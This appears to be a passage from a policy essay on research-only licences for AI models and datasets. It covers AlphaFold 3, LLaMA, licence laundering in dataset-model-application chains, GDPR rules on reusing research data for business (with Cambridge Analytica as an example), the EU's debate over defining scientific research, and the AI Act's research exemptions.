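DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team by August 2026, though the web server is still running. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, the computational biologist John Moult says the breakup will do little damage because other people now do the same work. DeepMind still uses research-only terms for a newer model that interprets DNA. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* (2025) makes the weights and predictions free only for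 certain non-commercial uses.

### Relicensing, breach and rebuilding

A research model can become a product if its owner relicenses it, a user breaks the terms, or others rebuild what it can do. Suppose the pothole laboratory had released its weights for research only. It could still license them to its spin-out at any time, because the licence doesn't restrict the owner. The research-only terms would also help the spin-out by keeping competitors from selling the same model. Isomorphic Labs is in a similar position, except that it helped develop AlphaFold 3.

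Suppose a rival company downloads the laboratory's weights and secretly builds them into its own inspection service. A licence is meant to stop this, and a court could order the rival to stop if the laboratory found out and the licence was enforceable. But the laboratory would have difficulty finding out, because the rival's customers see only a list of damaged roads. Licence terms also tend to get lost as people modify and republish a model, so a later user may not know that the restriction exists. The licence therefore mainly deters companies that check their sources and have something to lose by violating it.

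A third company might photograph the roads itself and train a new model. The laboratory's licence cannot prevent this, because the company has not used anything the licence covers. A patent on the method might, since it can apply even to someone who invents the method independently, but patents add costs and delays. AlphaFold 3 was especially easy to rebuild in this way because its makers published the method and most of the important data were already public. A model that depended on private hospital records would be harder to rebuild.

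Owners try to make their models harder to rebuild by restricting how others use the output. DeepMind bans using it to train similar models, and Llama 2's license bans using it to improve other language models. The Alpaca project shows why owners worry, since it taught LLaMA to follow instructions with $500 of OpenAI's output. But Boltz-1 and OpenFold3 show that the restriction matters less if there is enough public data to learn from.

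### Hosted access and released weights

An owner can also keep the weights and let researchers use the model over the internet, as DeepMind did with its server. Language model companies usually offer an API, which lets a researcher's program send questions to a model on the company's computers and receive the answers. In June 2023, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta to ask whether it had considered an API or a controlled environment of its own for LLaMA (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

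Hosted access replaces some promises with technical limits. Biologists who receive AlphaFold 3's weights promise not to use them on behalf of a drug company, whereas the original server could not model most drugs. The owner can also see what people ask, block a user, or change the model after discovering a problem. Researchers can't leak the weights because they never receive them. But they do receive the model's answers, and only the terms of use prevent someone from training a rival model on those.

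Researchers lose a good deal when they can reach a model only through a company's server. The Stanford group used both kinds of access in one project. They retrained LLaMA and could have examined how its weights produced an answer, but they could only send questions to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI withdrew that model in January 2024, so nobody can now repeat their comparison, though someone who had kept the original LLaMA weights could still use them. Privacy is another difficulty. As ljmartin points out, a company with a commercially sensitive project would hardly want to enter its molecules on another firm's server.

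OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give approved outside researchers free API credit. Unlike the LLaMA and AlphaFold 3 releases, these programmes cover models that are also on sale. The research purpose determines who pays, and a researcher who founds a company can usually keep using the models by opening an ordinary account, so a change of purpose causes few legal problems. But the credit does not give academics the access to a model's internal workings that some safety and reliability research needs.

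### Protecting the public or the owner's market

Meta said it chose a research licence to prevent misuse. The senators, who were worried about fraud, malware and harassment, thought Meta had done very little to prevent it. Their letter called the vetting and safeguards minimal and complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused. They also acknowledged that many experts want open models because a larger community can then find and fix their weaknesses.

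A non-commercial condition is a poor way to prevent fraud, because it will not deter someone willing to break criminal law but does exclude a company that wants to build a useful product. Screening applicants could have helped, but only as long as none of the thousands of people with access shared the files. If a model could help someone make a weapon, a single leak might cause serious harm, so hosted access with proper checks is much safer than a research licence.

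Within five months, Meta offered a better model to almost everyone, which suggests that it did not regard wide distribution as a serious danger. It first had testers inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful answers, and it added a policy against illegal and deceptive use. These steps may have made the model safer, but Meta could not monitor how people used it after downloading it.

The commercial motive is much clearer for AlphaFold 3 because DeepMind stated it openly. The terms are also better explained by commercial interests than by safety concerns. They let thousands of universities around the world apply but exclude every drug company, and they forbid training rival models. Since the model helps to find drugs, keeping it from drug companies could harm the public.

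However, the public may also benefit when an owner can protect its market. Scientific American mentions reports of tension at Google over giving AlphaFold away, since the model improved the company's reputation but made hardly any money. If companies could not reserve commercial uses, some would probably give academics nothing. DeepMind's restriction gave Isomorphic Labs a head start of about four months before companies could use a similarly accurate model for free on Chai-1's website. In return, academics received the weights of a model that few of them could have afforded to train. That seems a fair exchange for a tool of this kind, though DeepMind would have had a stronger case if it had released the code with the paper so that other scientists could check the results from the start.

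## What happens to non-commercial terms as datasets become models and applications

Meta and Google DeepMind attached research-only terms to models they had trained themselves. Someone who publishes a dataset on such terms has less control, because other people train models on it and others build applications with those models. Each is supposed to pass the restriction on, but most restrictive terms disappear from the licence labels along the way. It is often unclear whether anyone has broken a licence.

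### Whether a dataset's licence binds the model

Suppose the pothole laboratory publishes its photographs for non-commercial use only. A student trains a model on them and puts the weights online, and a software firm builds the weights into an app for insurers. The restriction holds only if the student repeats it in the model's licence and the firm reads and obeys that licence.

It is uncertain whether a student who trains a model on photographs licensed for non-commercial use has to release the model under the same term. Some licences have a share-alike clause, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to keep the original terms. This works well for a rearranged photo collection, but *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* says nobody knows whether a model's weights count as a derivative work of the training data. A plain non-commercial clause restricts what the student does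 with the photographs, so a student who trained the model for a thesis may have complied fully, even if a stranger later sells the model.

The student may not need the licence if fair use or a text and data mining exception already permits the training. In that case, the licence's conditions have little force under copyright law, and Creative Commons licences expressly do not apply to such uses. A contract could still bind the student, but not the firm, which never agreed to it.

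Dataset makers also often attach terms to material they do not own. Microsoft offers MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and web passages, for non-commercial research only, and warns that it "may not own the underlying rights in the documents". Microsoft can set conditions for its own contribution, such as the selection and the labels, but it cannot license articles that other people own.

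*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as more settled for the step from model to application. Programs use models much as they use other software components, and courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences. But applying those rulings to models assumes that someone owns copyright in the weights, which is as doubtful for the student's model as it was for LLaMA.

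### How often the labels survive

In July 2026 Jewitt and colleagues published a study of what they call licence laundering, the loss or replacement of licence terms as datasets become models and models become applications. They began with Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets and models, where a model's page can list its training datasets. They then searched GitHub for applications that named each model, and analysed the code to check that it used the model. They used software to identify each application's licence. They found 232,270 chains, each linking one dataset, one model and one application. Popular datasets and models appear in many chains, so they dominate the results.

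The researchers sorted the licences into seven categories:

- permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use;
- copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified software to share its source code;
- share-alike licences;
- machine learning licences, which forbid particular uses, such as surveillance;
- restrictive Creative Commons licences, which forbid commercial use, adaptations or both;
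- public domain dedications;
- unknown, where the label is missing or too vague to classify.

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three artifacts had an unknown licence. The creator of an unlicensed dataset keeps all rights, but people who build on it usually give their own work a definite label. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications use, has an Apache 2.0 label. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. The most heavily used tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounts for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquires a definite licence that its dataset lacked.

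The other 87,639 chains had a declared licence at every link. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of the chains that began with them, while terms in every category that imposes obligations survived in less than 7%. Share-alike terms, for example, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) had found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that 20.7% of non-commercial licence terms survived the step from dataset to model, and 6.7% survived the step from model to application.

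These figures exaggerate the contrast between permissive and restrictive terms. In the 2025 audit, about 91% of the licences in applications were permissive. A programmer who chose a licence without looking at the dataset would therefore match permissive terms about nine times out of ten and restrictive terms hardly ever, so the 95.1% figure is not evidence that anyone checked the dataset's terms.

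A changed label is not necessarily a breach either. An application's licence covers the programmer's own code, so the programmer can release that code under the MIT licence even if it downloads a non-commercial model from Hugging Face. The model's own terms still apply. The danger is that a company will check the application's label but not the model's. Jewitt and colleagues mention ai-gradio, an application that uses a non-commercial language model called SOLAR but has no recognisable licence of its own, so a business could not learn of the restriction from the application's label.

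The study also covers only models that declare their training data, which are just 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and the researchers drew their sample from the more popular of these models. Developers who disclose their data may be more or less careful about licences than those who don't, and the study cannot show which.

The labels are unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an earlier audit, compared the licences shown on Hugging Face with those the datasets' authors had chosen. The two fell into different categories in 66% of the cases it analysed, and the licence shown on Hugging Face was often more permissive. The 2026 audit of permissive licences found that 96.5% of datasets with a permissive label lacked the licence text, which people must pass on when they redistribute the material. Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse may then fall outside the licence. That is possible,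 but an owner who had labelled a dataset "MIT" would have some difficulty suing people who relied on that label.

### The example of wukong100m

Wukong100m is a dataset of about 100 million links to images with Chinese captions. Jewitt and colleagues traced it to 89 models, none of which kept its restrictive terms.

Researchers at Huawei and Sun Yat-sen University created the original dataset. In *Wukong*, Gu, Meng and colleagues describe entering 200,000 common keywords into the Chinese search engine Baidu and keeping up to 1,000 captioned images for each. They then filtered out small images, unsuitable captions and other poor material. A Hugging Face user, wanng, later published a version as *wukong100m* under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution, forbids commercial use and has a share-alike clause.

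The July 2026 study describes these terms as prohibiting derivatives, but the licence allows them if they are non-commercial and carry the same terms. The legal position of the 89 models therefore depends largely on whether a trained model is a derivative of the dataset, which is unsettled. If it is, a developer who relied on the licence and published the model on other terms broke the licence. If it is not, the developers may have had no duty to pass the terms on, and those who trained their models for research may all have complied.

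The photographers gain little in either case. Developers have to download the pictures themselves, as with LAION-5B. Neither Huawei nor wanng could license those pictures, and the non-commercial term protects at most the work of compiling the list. A photographer who objects to a commercial model would have to rely on copyright in the photograph itself.

### NVIDIA's research model

Some developers do carry restrictions forward. NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 is an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. It ranked first on a standard benchmark in August 2024, and companies would have liked to use it to search their own documents. The model's page, *NV-Embed-v2*, rules out all commercial use and directs businesses to the NeMo Retriever models, which NVIDIA licenses separately for a fee.

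*The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) traces the restriction to the training data. An NVIDIA representative had written on the model's discussion page that it "employed the noncommercial datasets for training", without naming them. Sanchez and Dehnad identify MS MARCO as one, because the model's paper lists it. NVIDIA (2025) writes in the documentation for one of its commercial embedding models that MS MARCO "restricts commercial licensing", so the company assembled a new training set from question-and-answer datasets with commercial licences and added synthetic examples from a language model.

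Replacing a non-commercial model with a commercially licensed one avoids the legal problem, but it can mean waiting for a model that performs as well. Sanchez and Dehnad tested thirteen embedding models on 1,000 questions that require facts from several passages, counting how many of the needed passages appeared in the first five results. Until mid-2026, the best model with a commercial licence trailed the non-commercial NV-Embed-v2 by 2.31 percentage points. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, released in July 2026, closed the gap, and companies can run it on their own computers without paying for a licence.

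The restriction also suited NVIDIA's business because it sent customers to a paid product. But if NVIDIA had thought MS MARCO's terms did not apply to the model, it could have sold that product without building a new training set. Its lawyers evidently considered the legal risk worth avoiding.

Smaller developers have treated the same dataset differently. In *The model has apache-2.0 license tag*, a user called TheBurgmaster asked how a model trained on MS MARCO could have a permissive label, and the model's maintainer replied, "I have to change the permission for the model I guess." Academics can also lose track of the terms. Sanchez and Dehnad examined three leading research systems that got their best results with NV-Embed-v2, and found that none of the papers mentioned its non-commercial licence. A company reproducing those results in a product would have to discover the restriction itself.

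### A university model with its own restriction

The SHARE language models, from Erasmus University Rotterdam and the Open University, are for research and teaching in the social sciences and humanities. Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (*SHARE*, 2026) trained them on Wikipedia, old books and academic publications. Asking every author for permission was impractical, so they relied on the EU's research exceptions for text and data mining.

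The SHARE models' licence forbids commercial use and distillation (training another model on their output). It also limits how people may use the models to generate text. The copyright exceptions do not clearly require these restrictions, because they regulate copies of the works and the models may contain hardly any copies. When the researchers prompted the models with excerpts from the training texts, the models reproduced only disclaimers and standard headers.

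Gonçalves and colleagues chose the restriction after talking to authors and publishers. Many of them had made their work free to read but objected to companies profiting from it, and some papers carried non-commercial licences. A permissive licence would have let companies charge for a model trained on that work. The ban on distillation is meant to block the obvious way around the restriction, but like DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3's predictions, it probably binds only people who accepted the terms.

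SHARE comes close to answering the charge of data laundering, because the university uses the exception but does not hand the commercial value to a company. The university chose to do this, however, and another could rely on the same exceptions and release its weights under the MIT licence. A single exception also may not cover the whole project. The researchers did some of the training on American servers, using text already converted into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model processes. Tokenised text is still a copy, so that part of the work probably needs a defence under American law.

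Other universities may follow. A Lithuanian team wrote Vytautas Magnus University's *NewGenLTU Open RAIL-M License* (2026) for its own models, partly because of limits on the use of its datasets.

### The Montreal Data License

The Montreal Data License of 2019 was an attempt to remove the ambiguity at the start of the chain. Its drafters, mostly from the company Element AI and the research institute Mila, thought "non-commercial" too vague for machine learning. It is unclear, for example, whether the term excludes a company's scientist doing basic research, or a university office that later patents the results. They proposed separate rights that a dataset's owner can grant:

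| Right | What the user may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Train or test models to measure their performance | No reuse of the trained model |
| Research | Create and improve models | Results stay under the same research terms |
| Publication | Release the resulting models | Recipients may only do research and publish |
| Internal use | Use the model's output inside the organisation, even for profit | No output for outsiders |
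| Output commercialisation | Sell the output, for instance through an online service | No handing over of the model |
| Model commercialisation | Sell the model or build it into a product | None of the above |

*Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* gives the example of a dataset of past share prices. An investment firm with the research right could test whether a model predicts prices, but it could not trade on the predictions. With the internal-use right, it could use them to trade its own money. To sell forecasts to customers, it would need the right to commercialise output.

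This is much clearer than a bare non-commercial clause. If the pothole laboratory had granted only the publication right, the student would have known to release the weights for research only. The owner could also let companies experiment for free and charge them once they had a product, which is a sensible way to make a new authorisation workable. But even a clear licence cannot give the laboratory rights over photographs that others own.

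The drafters hoped dataset makers would adopt the licence, as programmers had adopted a few standard software licences. There is no clear sign that any widely used dataset was released under it. MS MARCO, Books3 and wukong100m all circulated under other terms. Choosing a familiar Creative Commons licence saves a dataset's owner time and avoids the need to explain six separate rights to every user, so the clearer licence had little chance of being adopted unless a large website promoted it.

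### What provenance records could fix

Software companies already keep bills of materials, which list the components of a program and their licences. Two standards for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover datasets and models, but Jewitt and colleagues found that no tool fills in the entries automatically. They want Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licences of an artifact's sources next to the artifact's own licence and to warn users about conflicts.

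This would help companies that want to obey the rules but don't know they are breaking them. Adding a warning to ai-gradio's page would take almost no effort. Starting would also be fairly easy, because many of the unlicensed chains begin with the same few datasets, and correcting the records for those would improve thousands of applications.

The 2025 audit came with a prototype, LicenseRec, which could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications. Some of these repairs would only tell users about a restriction, though. A company already selling a service built on a non-commercial model would still need the owner's permission or a different model.

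Records also depend on developers, who may prefer not to name their sources. *The Data Provenance Initiative* found that closer copyright scrutiny discourages them from doing so. Listing a pirated or non-commercial dataset gives a claimant evidence, and a model that lists nothing doesn't stand out, because more than 90% of models have no declaration. Websites could require the information, but it would be hard to verify because one can seldom tell from a model's weights which datasets it was trained on.

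Even with a complete record, courts or legislators would still have to decide whether a model is a derivative work and whether the dataset's maker had any rights to license. Until they do, Jewitt and colleagues advise owners who need compliance to use contracts or gated access as well as a label. The pothole laboratory could ask each user to sign in and accept its terms before downloading the photographs. It would then know whom to contact about a breach, but it would lose some users, and any remaining user could still pass the files on, as happened with LLaMA.

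## Personal data reused for research and then for business

Copyright and licences protect the people who made or compiled a dataset. Any people the data describe also have rights, which the compiler cannot waive for them. In the EU these rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR makes it fairly easy to reuse personal data for research, but it has no similar allowance for then using the data for business. EU legislators are now debating what counts as research, and their decision will determine how many companies can use the research allowance.

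### Purpose limitation and the exception for research

An organisation that collects personal data must specify its purpose and may not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. This rule, called purpose limitation, allows some new uses. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the organisation must consider the factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which include how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards are in place.

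Some business uses pass this test. In the 2022 *Digi* case, a Hungarian internet provider had copied its customers' records into a second database to test its systems and correct errors. The EU's Court of Justice saw a real link between correcting errors and serving subscribers, but held that the provider could not keep the copy longer than the testing required.

Scientific research does not have to pass the test in the same way, because Article 5(1)(b) treats it as compatible with any original purpose. A hospital that scanned hearts to treat patients may study the scans for early signs of heart failure, even if no patient expected this. Researchers may also keep personal data for longer than other users, and they can refuse a request to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair their work. Member states may restrict some other rights, such as the right to object.

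In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers should use only the data they need and replace names with codes if the study still works that way. If the study can be done with data that identify nobody, they must use such data. The pothole laboratory needs only road surfaces, so it should blur passers-by before training. This would also solve most of the spin-out's problem, since the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Heart scans and voice recordings are much harder to make anonymous without losing what the researchers want to study.

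### The way out of research

Suppose the hospital's researchers finish their study and a company asks for the scans to develop a diagnostic program for sale. The rule that allowed the scans to be used for research does not cover this use. The hospital has to compare the company's purpose with the treatment for which it took the scans, and the research study does not change that comparison. The company needs its own legal basis, such as the patients' consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs. Because the scans are health data, the company also needs one of a short list of special justifications, which does not include developing software for sale.

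The restriction covers the personal data, but not everything researchers learn from them. If the study finds that a certain shape of the heart muscle tends to precede heart failure, any company can use that fact. It is harder to determine whether the restriction covers a trained model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it. The GDPR does not apply to the later use of an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If the hospital's model is anonymous, a company could therefore take it over without the patients having a say. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want legislators to close this gap.

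### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of research methods and tools being used commercially predates the GDPR. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had shown that people's "likes" on Facebook predict their personality. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the same university, signed a contract through his own firm with a company affiliated with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He agreed to collect Facebook profiles, calculate personality scores and match them with American voter records. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out these facts in 2019.

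Kogan already had a Facebook app from his academic work. This was useful because Facebook was about to stop new apps from collecting data about a user's friends, while existing apps could continue for another year. He renamed the app, changed its terms and used it for the contract. It offered people a small payment to fill in a personality survey, then asked for access to their profiles. About half of them refused at first, so the app began to display a promise that it would not download names or other identifying information. But it did collect each user's Facebook ID, which leads to a profile showing their name.

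Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app. Kogan obtained data through them on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had not been asked for permission. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, later put the worldwide total at up to 87 million people.

Kogan's academic work was genuine, but he collected this data to fulfil a contract, so the case is closer to a false research claim than to honest research later commercialised. The FTC did not need to decide that, because it found that the company had deceived users with the promise about identifying information. That deception would have been just as unlawful if Kogan had used the data only for science. American law had no general rule restricting data to the purpose for which it was collected.

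The British authority looked more closely at the platform and the university. In October 2018 it fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law, for failing to protect its users' data. It also recommended that universities examine the risks when academics use personal data in both their research and their own companies. Ethics committees had long reviewed how researchers treat participants, but far fewer people checked what happened to the data afterwards.

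### Deleting the models as well as the data

Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 and asked Kogan and the consultancy to delete the data. The Information Commissioner's Office found that Facebook did not do enough to make sure they had. Even after deleting every profile, the consultancy would still have had the personality scores and the formulas that produced them, which were what it had paid for.

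The FTC's December 2019 order required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data from the app and any work product that originated from them, even in part, including algorithms and equations. Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, agreed to a similar requirement in a settlement. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with court orders to hand over illegal profits. A company that may keep its model loses little by deleting the data after training.

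The remedy had almost no practical effect in this case. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not defend itself, and the elections for which it had built its models were over. But the FTC has since used it against companies that were still in business:

- Everalbum, a photo storage app, had to delete face recognition models that it had trained on its users' pictures (2021);
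- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent (2022);
- the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete its customers' images and any face recognition models built with them, and to tell outside companies that had received them to do the same (2023).

None of these companies had claimed to be doing research. The orders show that a regulator can treat a model as the product of wrongdoing even if no one can find personal data in it. This goes further than the Munich court's ruling on song lyrics, which depended on proof that the model had memorised them. In its 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepts that an authority may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data if milder measures are not enough.

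Deletion works best when a single company holds both the data and the model and has good records of how it made them, but even then it can come too late. Everalbum, which had moved into selling face recognition under the name Paravision, said it had already released a new model trained without its users' photos. A deletion order cannot easily remove what engineers learned from building the first model, and an inspector would have difficulty telling whether they used the old model's output to train the new one.

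Cost is another difficulty. Everalbum could replace its models, but a large language model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the unlawful data may be a tiny part of what went into it. An authority will hesitate to order the whole model destroyed for that, and nobody can yet reliably remove one person's data from a trained model. EU governments seem to accept this. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position from June, a developer should erase sensitive data that end up in a model by accident. If that is impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort, the developer only has to keep the data out of the model's output and away from other people. This rule is sensible for accidents but would be a poor one for a company that deliberately trained a product on research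 data, because the more expensive the model, the safer the company would be from having to delete it.

### The proposed definition of scientific research

Because later deletion is so uncertain, it matters a lot who may use the research rule. The GDPR's binding articles do not define scientific research. Under its preamble, the term should be interpreted broadly to include applied and privately funded research. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

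The proposed Article 4(38), quoted in full in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), covers any research that can also support innovation, "such as technological development and demonstration". The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways. It must also aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

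The Commission also wanted to strengthen the research rule. According to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, further use for research would automatically count as compatible, so researchers would not have to apply the Article 6(4) test. If informing everyone whose data they reuse would be impossible or disproportionately difficult, a public notice could be enough. A wide definition of research would therefore let companies benefit from these looser requirements.

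The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed the changes for research but asked for a clearer definition.

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, went further and removed the definition. EDRi, which represents digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). However, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) moved many of the definition's criteria to the preamble, where they can guide a judge but are not binding. The draft also included the useful principle that whether something is research should depend on objective characteristics and not only on what the organisation declares.

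By April the authorities had adopted their own guidelines on research, Guidelines 1/2026, and several governments wanted a common definition after all. The country chairing the talks wrote a new one, drawing on the guidelines. According to its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the definition rests on principles that can fit different fields and national practices. The version in the Council of the EU's June draft requires research to:

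- be autonomous and independent;
- aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing;
- generate new scientific knowledge or complement what exists;
- follow a systematic method that meets the standards of the field, including ethical ones;
- produce verifiable and transparent results.

The June draft drops the Commission's reference to technological development and demonstration from the definition, but companies can still qualify. The preamble accepts research by private bodies in industry and allows commercial use of research results. It also lets researchers withhold some results to protect trade secrets, which makes the demand for transparency considerably weaker for a company than for a university.

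The word "outcome" clearly covers a published finding and excludes a table of patients' records, but there may be disputes over whether it covers a trained model. If it does, a company could cite the preamble when it turns its research model into a product. But the preamble cannot override the articles, so if the model contains personal data, the company would still need a legal basis for using it.

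### The 22 amendments in Parliament

Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats are the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file. They at first left the Commission's definition largely unchanged, then proposed opposing definitions. Wyber reports that Salla follows the definition of research and development used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kaljurand would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest and delete the sentence about commercial interests.

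Members tabled 22 amendments to the definition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*. Four would delete it. Eight would include development with research, as the Commission does. The Socialists and Democrats also want to separate research from "commercial monetization, tracking, or profiling activities". Several groups want to require a systematic method, and one amendment would require a "genuine intention" to produce verifiable results, which would bring back the problem of proving intent.

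Members also disagree about whether AI development counts as research. One liberal amendment would confirm that developing and testing AI systems can be research if it meets the general conditions. Others would accept it as research only until the system goes on the market, and members on the far left and far right would exclude AI development altogether. That exclusion would be hard to defend, because it would cover a university's model for reading heart scans as well as a company's chatbot.

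Wolters Kluwer sees broad agreement that commercial research can qualify, which is hard to reconcile with Kaljurand's amendment. One possible explanation is that removing the sentence that expressly allows commercial interests does not forbid them. A judge would then have to decide whether a company's project was autonomous and in the public interest, and some projects would qualify.

### The position in December 2026

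The GDPR still has no binding definition of scientific research. The Council had hoped to settle its position in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to the industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* page. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with Parliament can start only when Parliament has its own position. The Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's internal talks paused after a split within the EPP, its largest group.

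The negotiations had not begun by 27 November, according to Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, welcomes the Council's progress but wants the text to recognise exploratory work and replication studies. In March, EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

Until then, the authorities' guidelines matter more than usual because they are the most detailed account of what regulators will accept. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) criticizes the shift of much of what remained of the reform into preambles and EDPB guidance, which it argues left regulators stronger than before. That criticism is fair for the package as a whole, but the Council put the research definition back into a binding article.

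Wyber expects the definition to become a reference point for EU laws outside data protection, including copyright, where the courts in the LAION case had to work out for themselves what research means.

### The Data Governance Act's narrower line

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 already distinguishes research from companies' product development, a distinction the Commission wants to avoid. The Act deals partly with the reuse of protected data held by public bodies, such as health or statistical records. Recital 25 of its preamble gives research a broad meaning, whatever the institution's structure or funding, but excludes research by a company "with the aim of developing, enhancing or optimising products or services".

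Under this wording, a drug company's study of how a disease spreads through the body could count as research, but its trial of a new drug would not. The hospital could study its scans, but the diagnostic company's product development would not count as research. The test is the aim of the work, so employing respected scientists or using good methods would not change the result.

However, the passage was written only to help public bodies decide who may get data at a reduced fee or free of charge. A company that doesn't qualify can still apply for the data and pay the full fee. Under the GDPR, a company whose work doesn't count as research may be unable to reuse the data at all, so criteria that are reasonable for a discount could be too strict there.

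The Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move what remains of it into the Data Act. The Commission's package would still define research differently in the GDPR and in the new Data Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers*. A university and a company working on the same project would have to check both definitions.

### Should commercial research count?

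Companies pay for most research and development in the EU, and much of it benefits the public. If a drug company's scientists and a university's scientists study the same records by the same methods, patients face much the same risk from both. A rule based only on who employs the researchers would also be easy to avoid, because the company could pay the university to do the work. The EPP member Axel Voss argues, in a justification that Wyber quotes, that the test should be the purpose, method and contribution to knowledge, not the type of institution. Article 89 would still require the company to minimise and protect the data.

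Wyber, who writes for a campaign representing researchers, universities and libraries, adds that the EU is spending heavily to attract AI scientists, so it would be odd to rule that building and testing AI is not science.

One objection is that much ordinary business fits the Commission's wording. A social network that tests a new way of ranking posts is applying existing knowledge in a novel way, and its engineers work systematically. If the test counts as research, the network can reuse years of users' messages to their friends without checking whether this is compatible with why users wrote them. The requirement to aim at society's general knowledge and wellbeing is supposed to prevent this, but almost any company can describe its product as good for society.

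The Cambridge Analytica case is a useful test of the drafts. Kogan's project used an established scientific method in a new way and served a commercial interest, both of which the Commission's text allows. A judge could reject it for breaching ethical standards, because the app's users were lied to. Without that lie, the judge would have had to decide whether the project contributed to general knowledge. The Council's June text makes the decision easier. Kogan worked to a client's specification and the results went to the client, so the project was neither independent nor transparent. A court can establish both facts from a contract and a list of publications.

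The Council's approach is the better one for this reason, although it does not solve the problem of a company that both does research and sells products. Somebody has to sign for the transfer when a hospital gives scans to a company, but a company's research team can give a model to its product team without anything leaving the company. If personal data are involved, the GDPR requires a legal basis for the second use in both cases, but within a company only its own staff will know that the purpose has changed. The Socialists and Democrats' proposal to keep research separate from commercial use addresses this problem directly. It would work best if the company also had to record when it moved data or a model from research to a product, and on what legal basis, so that a regulator could ask to see the record.

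## The EU AI Act's exemption for research models

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties begin when someone supplies a model to others or starts using it, as with the rules for machines and toys. Work before that point is largely exempt. The Act does not define scientific research, and the definition that legislators are negotiating for the GDPR would apply only in data protection law.

### Two exemptions

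Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, including use by its own developer. The exemption can be permanent. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. That model could stay outside the Act for as long as biologists remain its only users.

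Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A company developing a chatbot for sale can rely on this exemption, but only until launch. The preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, calls such work product-oriented research. Recital 25 also keeps the Act's rules on real-world testing in force, so a company testing an unfinished recruitment system on actual job applicants must follow those rules.

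Developers would rather have the lasting exemption, but the word "sole" makes it hard to get. A model with a second purpose doesn't qualify, and the developer must both build and use the model for science. A commercial chatbot does not become exempt under Article 2(6) when a sociologist uses it to analyse interviews, because recital 25 keeps all other AI systems used in research under the Act. Recital 109 is looser, exempting people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties for those models. Pistillo thinks the stricter article prevails, because the EU's Court of Justice does not let a recital override an article.

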